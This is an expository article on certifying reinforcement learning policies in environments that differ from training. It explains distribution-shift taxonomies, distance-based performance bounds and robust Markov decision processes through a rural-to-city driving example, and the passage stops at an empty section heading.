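# Certifying the performance of reinforcement learning policies in environments that differ from training

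## What a performance certificate for an unfamiliar environment says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. Policies often perform well in the environments they were trained in and badly elsewhere. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that perform badly on even slightly altered versions of the training task. A performance certificate addresses this problem before deployment with a proof that a policy's performance will reach at least a given level in every case of a stated set. If the proof relies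 on sampling, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

Suppose a car's driving policy was trained on rural roads and is now used in a city. Junctions are far more frequent, and many have layouts that did not appear in training. Pedestrians step off the kerb, and other drivers cut in and leave smaller gaps. The camera images also differ, with street lighting, reflections and the shadows of buildings. The slides for *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the computer-vision conference CVPR, list typical failures of learned driving policies, including late braking in fog, sideways drift near intersections, collision risk at crossings and overfitting to the geometry of the training roads.

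A policy can lose much of its reward in an unfamiliar environment. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) re-analysed published results from the driving simulator CARLA for seven training methods whose policies had learned on highways. On layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels, policies from six of the methods lost more than 80% of the reward they had earned in training. The seventh method's policy lost about 58%, but it had also earned the least in training. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published curves.

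### The environment and its contexts

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the car, the state includes the road and the position and speed of everyone on it, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The policy rarely has access to the whole state, so an observation function determines what it receives, such as a camera image.

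A rollout, or episode, is one run of the policy from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. The starting state, the transitions and sometimes the policy are random, so two rollouts in the same environment can have different returns. The usual measure of performance is therefore the expected return, J(π, M), of policy π in environment M.

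A single Markov decision process describes one environment, but a certificate for the city has to cover many. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) provides a model for this. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location and device. These features stay the same throughout a visit and affect everything that happens in it. The paper calls such features the context, and defines a contextual Markov decision process as a function that assigns a Markov decision process M(c) to every context c. These processes share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may differ.

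Hallak and colleagues assumed no probability distribution over contexts. Kirk and colleagues use a version with one, p(c), so the policy's overall performance is the average of J(π, M(c)) over contexts drawn from p. Without a distribution, there is no average environment and no "95% of environments", so a certificate can only cover every context or the worst one. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the number that generates a level. The usual protocol is to train a policy on 200 fixed levels and test it on the full range. For the car, the context consists of road layout, traffic, weather, time of day and the journey to be made. The policy can observe some of this directly, such as rain, but has to infer the rest, such as how aggressively people drive locally.

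### Which part of the environment changes

Two contexts can differ in several ways, and a proof that allows for one kind of difference may be silent on another. Wibowo and colleagues sort the possibilities by writing one step of interaction as a product of probabilities:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here o is the observation, r is the reward, and p(s) is the distribution of states at the start of an episode. A distribution shift occurs when at least one factor changes. Four of the factors belong to the environment. The factor p(a | s, o) belongs to the policy, and it can change without retraining, for example when engineers run the same network at lower numerical precision or on different hardware.

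| Change from country to city | Part that changes |
|---|---|
| Junction layouts, parked cars, how many pedestrians are about when the journey begins | Starting states |
| How pedestrians move, how other drivers react, how well the tyres grip | Dynamics (the transition function) |
| A different camera angle, sensor noise, a dirty lens | Observations |
| A different destination, a heavier penalty for delay | Reward |

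How a change is classified depends partly on what one counts as the state. Kirk and colleagues place weather and lighting under observations. Wibowo and colleagues place appearance that stays fixed during the drive under starting states, count lighting that changes during the drive as dynamics, and reserve observations for the camera. Either convention works, but anyone who reads a certificate for "changes in observation" needs to know which one its makers followed. Traffic that follows the same rules as in training produces new scenes every second without changing the transition function. The dynamics change only if the rules change, for example if drivers no longer yield.

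A policy's sensitivity to changes in one part of an environment does not reliably predict its sensitivity to changes in another. Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed published results for a simulated running robot, in which a policy trained without noise earned a return of 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return to 901 when added to the policy's observations, but only to 3,790 when added to its actions. They point out that noise of the same numerical size may not be equally severe in the two cases, and conclude that a claim of robustness should cover only the changes evaluated. A certificate has the same limit because its proof covers only the parts that it allows to vary.

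An operator cannot always tell which part of the environment has changed. Suppose that an agent starts 70% of its episodes on the left and 30% on the right, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later the proportions swap, and a fault mirrors the camera image. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time. Both the starting states and the observations have changed, but a monitor that only counts images might detect nothing until the agent moves. This example, from Wibowo and colleagues, shows that looking at the inputs alone may not reveal whether a certificate's conditions still hold.

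### How deployment relates to training

The mildest case is a new environment from the same distribution as the training environments, such as another rural route chosen in the same way as the training routes. OATML (2019), a machine-learning group at Oxford, studied the game CoinRun with a limited number of training levels and found that policies could still fail dangerously on unseen levels from the same distribution. But a random sample of rural routes represents future rural routes, so a proof of performance can rely mostly on ordinary statistics.

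The city belongs to a different distribution, which may itself be stable. A simulator and a physical robot also have different distributions. Statistics from one distribution do not transfer to the other unless something links the two. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) proves guarantees for new tasks from an unknown distribution, provided the tasks used for certification come from that same distribution. It leaves transfer from simulation to reality, and a quantified shift between distributions, to future work.

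Conditions may also change over time, during training, after deployment or both. For example, roadworks may close a street, or drivers may adapt to automated cars. A certificate for the city in spring then needs further justification to apply in autumn. The relations can combine, since a car may move from country roads to a city that is itself changing.

### The form of a certificate

A certificate specifies a set of deployment cases and a performance level. The set might contain every image within a given distance of the true one, every distribution of routes within a given distance of the training distribution, or just the next route from the same source. If the proof uses sampled data, the certificate also has a confidence, which is the probability that the sampling produces a true statement. This is different from the probability that the car arrives safely. If the proof uses no sampling,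 the confidence is 1.

Schnitzer and colleagues fix a required performance B and define the safety of a policy π as the probability that its performance J(π, M) in a new environment M is at least B. They certify that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled data, the safety is at least 1 − ε. With success as the reward, B = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this means 99% confidence that in at least 95% of new environments the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time.

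A bound is sound if it holds whenever its assumptions do, tight if it lies close to the true value, and vacuous if it adds nothing to the known range of the reward. For example, "the success rate is at least 0" is sound but vacuous. Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate tightness with a track on which an agent must survive five steps, each with a probability p of slipping off. Its chance of success is (1 − p)⁵, about 0.90 for p = 0.02 and 0.59 for p = 0.1. Because they chose the distribution of p themselves, they could calculate the true safety for every B and compare it with their certificate, computed from 250 sampled values of p and 1,000 rollouts for each. The certified curve lay close to the true one, which is evidence of tightness; soundness follows from the proof. For more complex simulated tasks they had no such formula, so they estimated the true values from ten million rollouts per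 environment.

Performance bounds in this field can be vacuous. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) presents its bound's "non-vacuous certificates" for modern algorithms as an achievement. Its method also uses the bound during training, so that the theorem gives a useful guarantee for the resulting policy.

### Average, share of environments, single episode

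Certificates also differ in the quantity they bound. Suppose one policy completes every route in nine out of ten city districts and crashes on every route in the tenth, while another completes 90% of routes in each district. If the districts are equally likely, both policies have an average success rate of 90%, so a passenger taking a single trip in a random district faces the same 10% risk of failure with either. But if the operator requires 95% success within a district, the first policy meets the requirement in 90% of districts and the second in none.

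A policy's average success rate across environments loosely constrains the share of environments in which it performs well. If the average is at least 0.99, then by Markov's inequality the policy's success rate must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of environments. The policy could still fail every time in one environment in a hundred.

The appropriate guarantee depends on the use. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot in a new warehouse, where occasional slips are tolerable and long-run throughput matters, so a guarantee on each environment's expected return is natural. For a medical decision, where a single failure may be unacceptable, they recommend a guarantee on the next episode. The two guarantees also have different data requirements. Their next-episode guarantee needs a fresh environment for every rollout, because repeated rollouts in one environment are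 not independent draws of environment-outcome pairs.

### Robust, tested and certified policies

Designers train a robust policy to perform well even in bad conditions. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) writes this aim as max over π of min over U of J(π, U), where U ranges over an uncertainty set of possible observations, actions, transitions or rewards. An exact solution would also provide a certificate, the value of the inner minimum. For general uncertainty sets, however, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently, and training a neural network against sampled or learned disturbances does not prove that the worst one has been found.

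Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) brought together 17 robust algorithms in *RobustRLlib* and ran evaluations over 273 configurations of disturbances. The robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the shifts grew stronger. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

A policy can perform well in several unfamiliar environments and still perform poorly in others. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) studies policies that allocate computing resources to a service under varying traffic. One policy, trained on a single type of workload, never violated its service target on three other types. On two more types, which had sudden surges of traffic, its violations came to 13.7 and 19.1.

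A policy is certified when somebody has proved a bound on its performance. The policy need not be good, since a proven 20% success rate also counts, and an excellent policy may have no certificate. Certification also doesn't require a special kind of training. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues works on any finished policy and needs only rollouts.

### Three hundred rural routes

An invented driving example can be used to compare the different kinds of proof. A route scores 1 if the car completes it without a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of success. After training, the policy has driven 300 rural routes, drawn independently at random from the training distribution, and has completed all of them. Each route, with its traffic and weather, is one context, and the car drove each once. The record is therefore most directly relevant to the next rural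 episode, and the strength of the guarantee it supports there can be calculated.

On its own, the certificate proves nothing about city routes. Suppose every city route crosses a tramline and the policy always drives on when a tram approaches. If the countryside has no trams, this failure would not affect any of the 300 results. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally, without a formal proof, that the structure of a contextual Markov decision process alone almost certainly permits no guarantee, because one can construct contexts that defeat any generalisation from the others. A proof about the city needs a further premise that relates the two places, such as a measured distance between the distributions of rural and city routes, a limit on how far the camera images can differ, a model of how city traffic moves, or some drives in the city itself.

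## Bounds on reward from a measured difference between environments

The most direct way to relate a policy's performance in the countryside to its performance in the city is to start from a number for how much the two environments differ. If that number is small and the reward is bounded, the change in performance between them is limited. The limit depends on how one measures the difference, and the usual measures give quite different guarantees for the same two environments.

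### Four distances between distributions

Suppose that every route is either quiet or busy, and that 10% of the rural routes used in training and 30% of the city routes used in deployment are busy. The training distribution P is then (0.9, 0.1), and the deployment distribution Q is (0.7, 0.3).

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a finite list of cases, it equals ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, which is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 in the example. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common.

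The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), the average under Q of the log of the probability ratio q(x)/p(x). Here it is 0.154. Swapping P and Q gives 0.116, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. It is infinite if Q contains a case that P rules out. Proofs mostly use it through Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2). The smaller of the two KL values gives a bound of 0.24, slightly above the actual total variation of 0.2.

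The Hellinger distance is √(½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²). It also ranges from 0 to 1, and is about 0.182 in the example. Because of the square roots, a rise in probability from 0 to 1% adds far more to the distance than a rise from 50% to 51%.

The Wasserstein distance also requires a distance between individual cases. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. If quiet roads carry 10 vehicles per kilometre and busy roads 30, then 0.2 of the probability has to move by 20, and the Wasserstein distance is 4 vehicles per kilometre. If busy roads carried 60, it would be 10, while the other three measures would stay the same. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) surveys the uses of this idea and stresses that the underlying distance is a modelling choice. That distance could be based on joint movement for a robot arm,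 the length of the shortest path for navigation, or the difference between features learned by a network for images.

All four measures apply to any part of an environment that has a probability distribution. For contexts, they compare the mix of routes in the two places. For dynamics, each pair of state and action has its own distribution over next states, so the usual measure is the largest distance over all pairs. Observations work the same way, with one distribution of camera images per state. Total variation, KL and Hellinger are extremely sensitive to small changes in these images. If a noiseless camera brightens every pixel by one level, no image matches its old version and all three take their largest value, even though a person would hardly see the difference. A Wasserstein distance based on pixel differences stays small in this case.

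Estimating a distance from samples is easy only when the list of cases is short. Suppose somebody classifies 300 rural and 300 city routes as quiet or busy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the proportions of busy routes in both samples are within 0.10 of the true ones with 99% confidence. If the measured total variation distance is 0.2, the true distance is then at most 0.4, with the same confidence. Counting doesn't work for camera images or exact traffic positions, where no case occurs twice. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, point out that a finite sample has Hellinger distance 1 from any continuous distribution, including the one it came from. They consider estimating such distances for realistic problems largely unsolved. The Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source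 does shrink as the sample grows, but slowly when each case has many dimensions.

### The total variation bound

Between P and Q, some contexts become rarer and others more common. The probability that the rarer contexts lose equals the probability that the commoner ones gain, and this amount is the total variation distance TV(P, Q). In the worst case, all of it moves from contexts where the policy earns the highest possible return to contexts where it earns the lowest. If Δ is the gap between those two returns, then

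average return under Q ≥ average return under P − Δ · TV(P, Q).

For a success rate, Δ is 1, so a policy that succeeds on 99% of rural routes succeeds on at least 0.99 − 0.2 = 79% of city routes if the distance between the two environments is 0.2. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, prove the inequality for AI models that answer questions about images, where deployment brings new prompt wordings and formats. They also show that no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. Their example is a policy that earns the top reward on every familiar prompt and the lowest on a new prompt that appears with probability η, so its average reward falls by exactly Δη.

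In practice, the rural success rate and the distance between the environments are both estimates. If the policy completes all 300 rural routes, its success rate there is at least about 0.99 with 95% confidence. If the distance is estimated from the counts above, its upper limit is 0.4 with 99% confidence. The guaranteed success rate in the city then drops to 0.59, with a combined confidence of at least 94%.

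The bound also assumes that the policy does equally well in the same context wherever it occurs. "Busy" has to mean the same thing in both places, which it probably doesn't if city drivers cut in and rural ones keep their distance. Describing the contexts in more detail, with driver behaviour, junction types and lighting, can repair this. But the added detail cannot reduce the total variation distance and may increase it enough to make the bound useless, because differences that the coarse description averaged away now count.

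The tram example showed that rural results can hide a failure in the city. Tang and colleagues calculate how large such a hidden failure can be. They describe two policies that behave identically on every training format but differ on one unseen format, where one follows the new instruction and the other sticks to an old format. Both are optimal in training, but their test rewards differ by Δ times the probability of the new format. Two driving policies that differ only in whether they stop for an approaching tram could therefore have success rates 20 percentage points apart if a tram approaches on 20% of city routes.

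Tang and colleagues extend the result to a finite training set and a continuous deployment distribution. In that setting, infinitely many rules agree on all training cases but disagree on a positive share of deployment cases, and a preference for simple rules may favour a wrong one. This limits what we can identify from the training reward, but it doesn't imply that a given algorithm will learn the wrong rule.

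### Changed dynamics and the accumulation of errors

The total variation bound treats a whole route as one draw from a distribution. If the city changes the dynamics, each step can go differently, and the differences add up. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for this case. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the training and deployment transition probabilities over all states and actions, and let no reward exceed R_max in absolute value.

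The proof uses the state occupancy d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. The expected return is the average reward under d, divided by 1 − γ, so bounding the change in d between environments is enough to bound the change in return.

Probability enters d through the starting distribution μ and then flows through the transitions. If T is the table of transition probabilities once the policy has chosen the actions, this gives

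d = (1 − γ)μ + γ d T.

Writing the equation for both environments and subtracting one from the other removes μ:

d_deploy − d_train = γ (d_deploy − d_train) T_deploy + γ d_train (T_deploy − T_train).

Now add up the absolute values over all states, and call the total for the left-hand side D. A transition table moves probability around without creating any, so the first term on the right contributes at most γD. The other term contributes at most 2γε, because a sum of absolute differences is twice the total variation distance. So D ≤ γD + 2γε, which rearranges to D ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). Each unit of D can change the return by at most R_max/(1 − γ), and therefore

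|return in deployment − return in training| ≤ 2γR_max ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is vacuous even though no transition probability has changed by more than one percentage point.

Some of this looseness is avoidable. The factor of 2 allows for rewards between −R_max and R_max. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the bound can be halved to 99 by the same argument used for the total variation bound, so a policy with a perfect training return of 100 is guaranteed a return of at least 1 in the new environment.

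The rest comes from how errors compound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of rewards at stake, roughly 100 steps' worth. The other arises because by step t the car has had t chances to leave the course it would have followed in training, and every later reward depends on whether it did. The proof adds the probabilities of leaving at each step, so the sum can exceed 1, although the true probability of having left cannot. Suppose the deployment environment gives the car a 1% chance per step of a crash that ends all reward. Its return is then Σ (0.99 × 0.99)ᵗ, about 50.3 instead of 100. This is the worst case, because at step t the two environments can still follow the same course with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. The table compares the bounds with this worst case for rewards between 0 and 1.

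| γ | ε | Largest return | Bound of Hossain and colleagues | Halved bound | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 198 | 99 | 49.7 |

The halved bound is nearly exact for small ε. For larger ε it overstates the possible loss, but even an exact bound would have to allow for a loss of half the return.

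Because the proof weights the transition differences by d_train, ε can be their average over the states and actions that the policy visits in training, rather than their maximum over all states and actions. Nearly the same bound holds when the observations change instead of the transitions. If the distributions of images differ by at most ε in every state, a policy that reacts only to the current image has action distributions that also differ by at most ε, and its return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ)² for rewards between 0 and 1.

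The paper by Hossain and colleagues, which is mainly about adjusting a finished policy's actions when its goals change, contains a similar bound for a change of policy. The bound's coefficient is 19,800 at γ = 0.99, and the total variation distances in their simulated robots were close to 1. They treat the bound as a qualitative description and base their claims about return on rollouts.

### The Hellinger bound for a black box

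Weber and colleagues need no model of the individual steps. They treat the whole system as a function with a bounded output and use only the mean and variance of that output under P. Their own systems are classifiers, but the theorem applies equally to a function whose input is a route with all of its random events and whose output is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the failure rate under P is e and the Hellinger distance is at most ρ, the failure rate under Q is at most

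e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e),

as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √e.

The proof represents each distribution as a vector of length 1 whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance between the distributions, so the vectors of similar distributions point in nearly the same direction. An expected loss is also an inner product. Weber and colleagues arrange these inner products in a table called a Gram matrix. Its determinant cannot be negative, which restricts the possible values of the expected loss under Q.

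For the quiet and busy routes, with e = 0.01 and ρ = 0.182, the city failure rate is at most 12.3%, so the guaranteed success rate is 87.7%, compared with 79% from total variation. Total variation gives the better guarantee if the city keeps the rural mix for 80% of its routes and adds 20% of an entirely new kind. The total variation distance is still 0.2, but the Hellinger distance rises to 0.325 and the Hellinger guarantee falls to 71%. Since both bounds are sound, an engineer who knows both distances can use the better one.

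Weber and colleagues computed certificates with 99% confidence for large image and language classifiers, including one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also created 100,000 artificial changes in the mix of categories for an image set and a set of reviews, and the measured error rates stayed well within the certified limits. They attribute the gap between the measured rates and the limits partly to random changes missing the worst case. It also arises because the certificate covers every change within the given distance, while the test varied only the mix of categories. None of these experiments involved a policy acting over time. For a policy, ρ would account for changed dynamics, because the distance between distributions of whole journeys includes the differences at every step.

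### Distributions that do not overlap

If every city route contains something that no rural route has, the total variation and Hellinger distances are both 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The total variation bound then guarantees only a success rate of at least −0.01, and the condition on ρ in the Hellinger bound fails. A finite set of training environments can cause the same problem. Tang and colleagues note that the distance between a finite pool of prompts and a continuous distribution can be 1. The total variation distance between 200 Procgen levels and the full range of N levels is 1 − 200/N, which is almost 1 for large N.

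A vacuous bound is sometimes the correct answer. In one experiment by Weber and colleagues, a classifier had to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The low digits were green and the high ones red in training, and the colours were swapped in the test, so the two distributions had no image in common. The classifier learned to rely on colour and failed on the test images. A guarantee in such a case requires an added assumption that rules this behaviour out.

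Smoothness is one such assumption. Suppose the policy's success rate falls by at most L for each additional vehicle per kilometre. Changing the traffic density by x vehicles per kilometre then lowers the success rate by at most Lx, so the average success rate falls by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. With L = 0.01 and the earlier distance of 4, the city success rate is at least 95%. This bound holds even if the rural and city distributions don't overlap. If all rural roads carried exactly 10 vehicles per kilometre and all city roads exactly 14, the total variation distance would be 1, but the guarantee would still be 95%.

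The bound depends on L, however, and L can be large because a collision makes reward jump and a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash. The bound can also fail if the distance ignores a relevant difference. For example, a distance that counts only vehicles per kilometre places a street with a tram next to an identical street without one. L is also hard to compute for a neural network. Weber and colleagues cite a proof that finding the exact smoothness constant of networks with ReLU units, a common type, is NP-hard. In their comparison on artificial data, two earlier Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

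Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develop a Wasserstein bound for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step they compare the value of the policy's action with the value of the best action in that state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The sum of these shortfalls over a deployment episode is the expected rational value risk, and its average over the training episodes is the empirical rational value risk. The part of the gap between them that is due to the change of environment is at most

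L_s H · W(starting states) + H² L_s (L_p + 1) · W(transitions),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between training and deployment, taken for transitions at the worst state and action.

States at distance x differ in value by at most L_s x, where L_s is a constant. The constant L_p limits how much a difference in transitions adds at each step to the distance between the states reached in training and in deployment. The factor H² reflects the same accumulation as (1 − γ)² in the bound for changed dynamics. If H = 100, both constants are 1 and the transition distance is 0.001, the transition term is 20.

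To turn a limit on the risk into a minimum reward, we also need to know what the best policy would earn in the city. This is because, by a standard identity called the performance difference lemma, the shortfalls along a deployment episode add up to the best achievable return minus the policy's own return, provided that the comparison allows the best action in every state.

The full theorem also doubles the environment terms and adds terms for learning from limited data. One of these is 6H²√(ln(4H/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of training episodes. At H = 100, δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000,000, this term alone is 127, more than the largest possible return of 100.

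Qian and colleagues tested the direction of the prediction on two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, the game replaced up to 70% of the agent's actions with random ones, and in the test it replaced none. The gap in risk grew with the replacement rate, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the size of the bound, because a larger change of environment would widen the gap under almost any theory.

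The distance between two environments can also be estimated if they share causal structure. An environment is a chain of mechanisms, and a move to the city may change only one of them. Weber and colleagues consider the case where the proportions of the categories change but each category keeps its own distribution of images. The Hellinger distance between the full distributions of images and categories then equals the distance between the two lists of proportions. If the city differs only in its share of busy routes, and each type of route has the same probabilities of images and traffic positions in both places, the distance over all images and traffic positions is still the 0.182 from the quiet and busy example. The distance, which nobody can estimate in general, can then be estimated by counting how often each category occurs. But this assumes that the other mechanisms are the same in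 the city, which rural data cannot confirm.

### Worst-case evaluation from recorded data

The bounds so far multiply a distance by a constant that covers every possible environment. A calculation on recorded data can replace this constant with the actual effects of a change. Off-policy evaluation estimates the reward of a new policy from records of an older one, without running the new policy. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) combines it with a search for the worst case in a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a central one. The paper addresses both sampling error and changed environments, such as when a medicine first tried on young, healthy people is given to the elderly.

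The method assumes a finite number of states and actions. For each state s, the records contain n_s pairs of an action and the next state. These pairs form the centre of a ball with radius ρ_s. The algorithm begins with any value v(s) for each state and repeats the update

v(s) ← Σ π(a | s) r(s, a) + γ · min Σ μ(a, s′ | s) β(a) v(s′),

where the sums run over actions and next states and the minimum over all distributions μ in the ball. The factor β(a) is the probability of action a under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and corrects for the difference between them. With small enough radii and enough records, the values converge with high probability to the worst-case reward.

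Suppose that 95% of the recorded transitions from a state lead to a moving car, with value 80, and 5% to a blocked one, with value 20. The average next value is 77. If the two states are at distance 1 and the radius is 0.1, the minimum comes from shifting 10% of the probability from moving to blocked, which lowers the average to 71. A shift between two states of equal value would not lower the average, but a general bound would still have to subtract the full penalty for it.

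The search for the worst case treats each state separately, so it may combine worst cases that could never occur together. Wang and colleagues estimate that this widens their confidence interval by roughly the square root of the number of states. They accept the wider interval because the problem is in general NP-hard if the uncertainty in different states is linked. Robust training methods use similar balls to choose a policy, whereas here the policy is fixed.

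To cover sampling error, the possibility that the records misrepresent the environment they came from, Wang and colleagues set the radius to √(2τ/n_s) times the largest distance between any two state-action pairs, where a larger τ gives more confidence. For 10,000 recorded visits to a state, values of at most 100 and a failure probability of a little over 1% per state, the radius is about 6% of that largest distance, ignoring some much smaller terms. Moving to another environment requires a further allowance, and the old records can't be used to estimate its size.

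### Who supplies the distance

Without data from the city, someone has to assume a distance ρ, and the certificate guarantees a minimum success rate only if the city lies within ρ of the countryside. The bounds also give the largest distance at which a required success rate is still guaranteed. If the operator requires 90% success and the rural rate is 99%, the total variation bound allows a distance of up to 0.09 and the Hellinger bound one of up to 0.156. The operator still has to judge whether the city is that close, and few people have an intuition for a Hellinger distance of 0.156 between two sets of traffic scenes. Limits on physical quantities are easier to state, since an engineer may know how slippery a wet road can get or how far a camera mount can tilt.

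A middle option is to use recordings of the city that do not involve the policy. Traffic counts and street images help to estimate differences in contexts and starting states, but they are less useful for estimating differences in transitions, which depend on what the car does. Logs from human drivers contain actions, but the method of Wang and colleagues requires that the recorded driver had some chance of taking each action in each state. Human drivers rarely make the mistake that matters most, driving on in front of a tram, so their logs would contain little data about it.

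With enough suitable logs from the city, an evaluator could estimate the policy's reward there directly, without measuring how the city differs from the countryside. Trials of the policy in the city would make this even simpler. A distance bound is therefore most useful when deployment data are scarce, but that is also when the measured distance is hardest to justify.

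## Training against the worst environment in a chosen set

A distance bound takes a finished policy's performance in one environment and subtracts a penalty for how much another environment differs. Designers can also fix a set of environments before training and look for the policy whose worst result over that set is highest. That worst result is the certificate. Two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to compute it and founded the study of robust Markov decision processes.

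A robust Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, but an uncertainty set U of transition functions instead of a single one. The robust value of a policy π is its lowest expected return over the set:

J_U(π) = min over P in U of J(π, P).

If the city's transition function belongs to U, the policy earns at least J_U(π) there, because J_U(π) is the minimum over U. This guarantee requires neither a probability distribution over environments nor an estimate of which member of U is the real one.

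### The robust Bellman equation

U usually contains infinitely many transition functions, so nobody can try them one by one. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version replaces that average with its worst case, as in the update that Wang and colleagues apply to recorded data:

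v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ · min Σ p(s′) v(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions, the inner one over next states, and the minimum over U(s, a), the set of next-state distributions that U permits for action a in state s. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the algorithm takes the maximum over actions in place of the average.

Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so their average value is 8. Let U(s, a) contain every distribution within total variation distance 0.1 of this one. The worst distribution in the set moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst, which gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an average value of 7. For any number of states, the worst distribution comes from moving probability to the lowest-valued state, taking it from the highest-valued states first, until the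 total moved equals the radius.

Taking the minimum over the set of environments can change which action is best. If another action leads with certainty to a state worth 7.4, robust training selects it over the action worth 8 that ordinary training would select.

An algorithm can solve the equation by starting from v = 0 in every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. As *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a unique solution. With γ = 0.99 and values of at most 100, about 690 rounds bring the error below 0.1. If no reward is negative, the values rise towards the solution from below, so stopping early gives a lower but still sound bound.

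The solution v is a lower bound on the real expected return if the real transition function P is in U. The minimum over U is at most the average under P, so v(s) is at most the immediate reward plus γ times the average of v under P. Applying this inequality again to the v on the right replaces one more step with the real environment, and repeating this turns the right-hand side into the real expected return.

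### One worst case for each state and action

The equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. The result equals J_U(π) if the choice of distribution at one state and action never restricts the choice at another. Researchers call a set with this property (s, a)-rectangular, because it is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. In an s-rectangular set, choices at different states don't restrict each other, but choices for different actions in the same state may.

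Real environments rarely have this independence. Suppose a car must cross two junctions, and heavier traffic at one means lighter traffic at the other. It succeeds at the first with probability 0.9 − x and at the second with probability 0.9 + x, where x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Its chance of crossing both is 0.81 − x², which is never below 0.80. A rectangular set lets the two probabilities vary independently, so its worst case is 0.8 at both junctions, for a bound of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This bound is sound because the rectangular set contains all the linked cases, but it is lower than necessary because the set also contains combinations that cannot occur.

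Keeping the links makes robust training computationally hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, shows that a Bellman equation can give the solution for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor exactly when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Robust training over general sets is NP-hard even if the set is convex, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that non-rectangular sets have no Bellman update that shrinks the error in each round. Most methods therefore use rectangular sets, which give looser bounds.

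### Interval models learned from sampled environments

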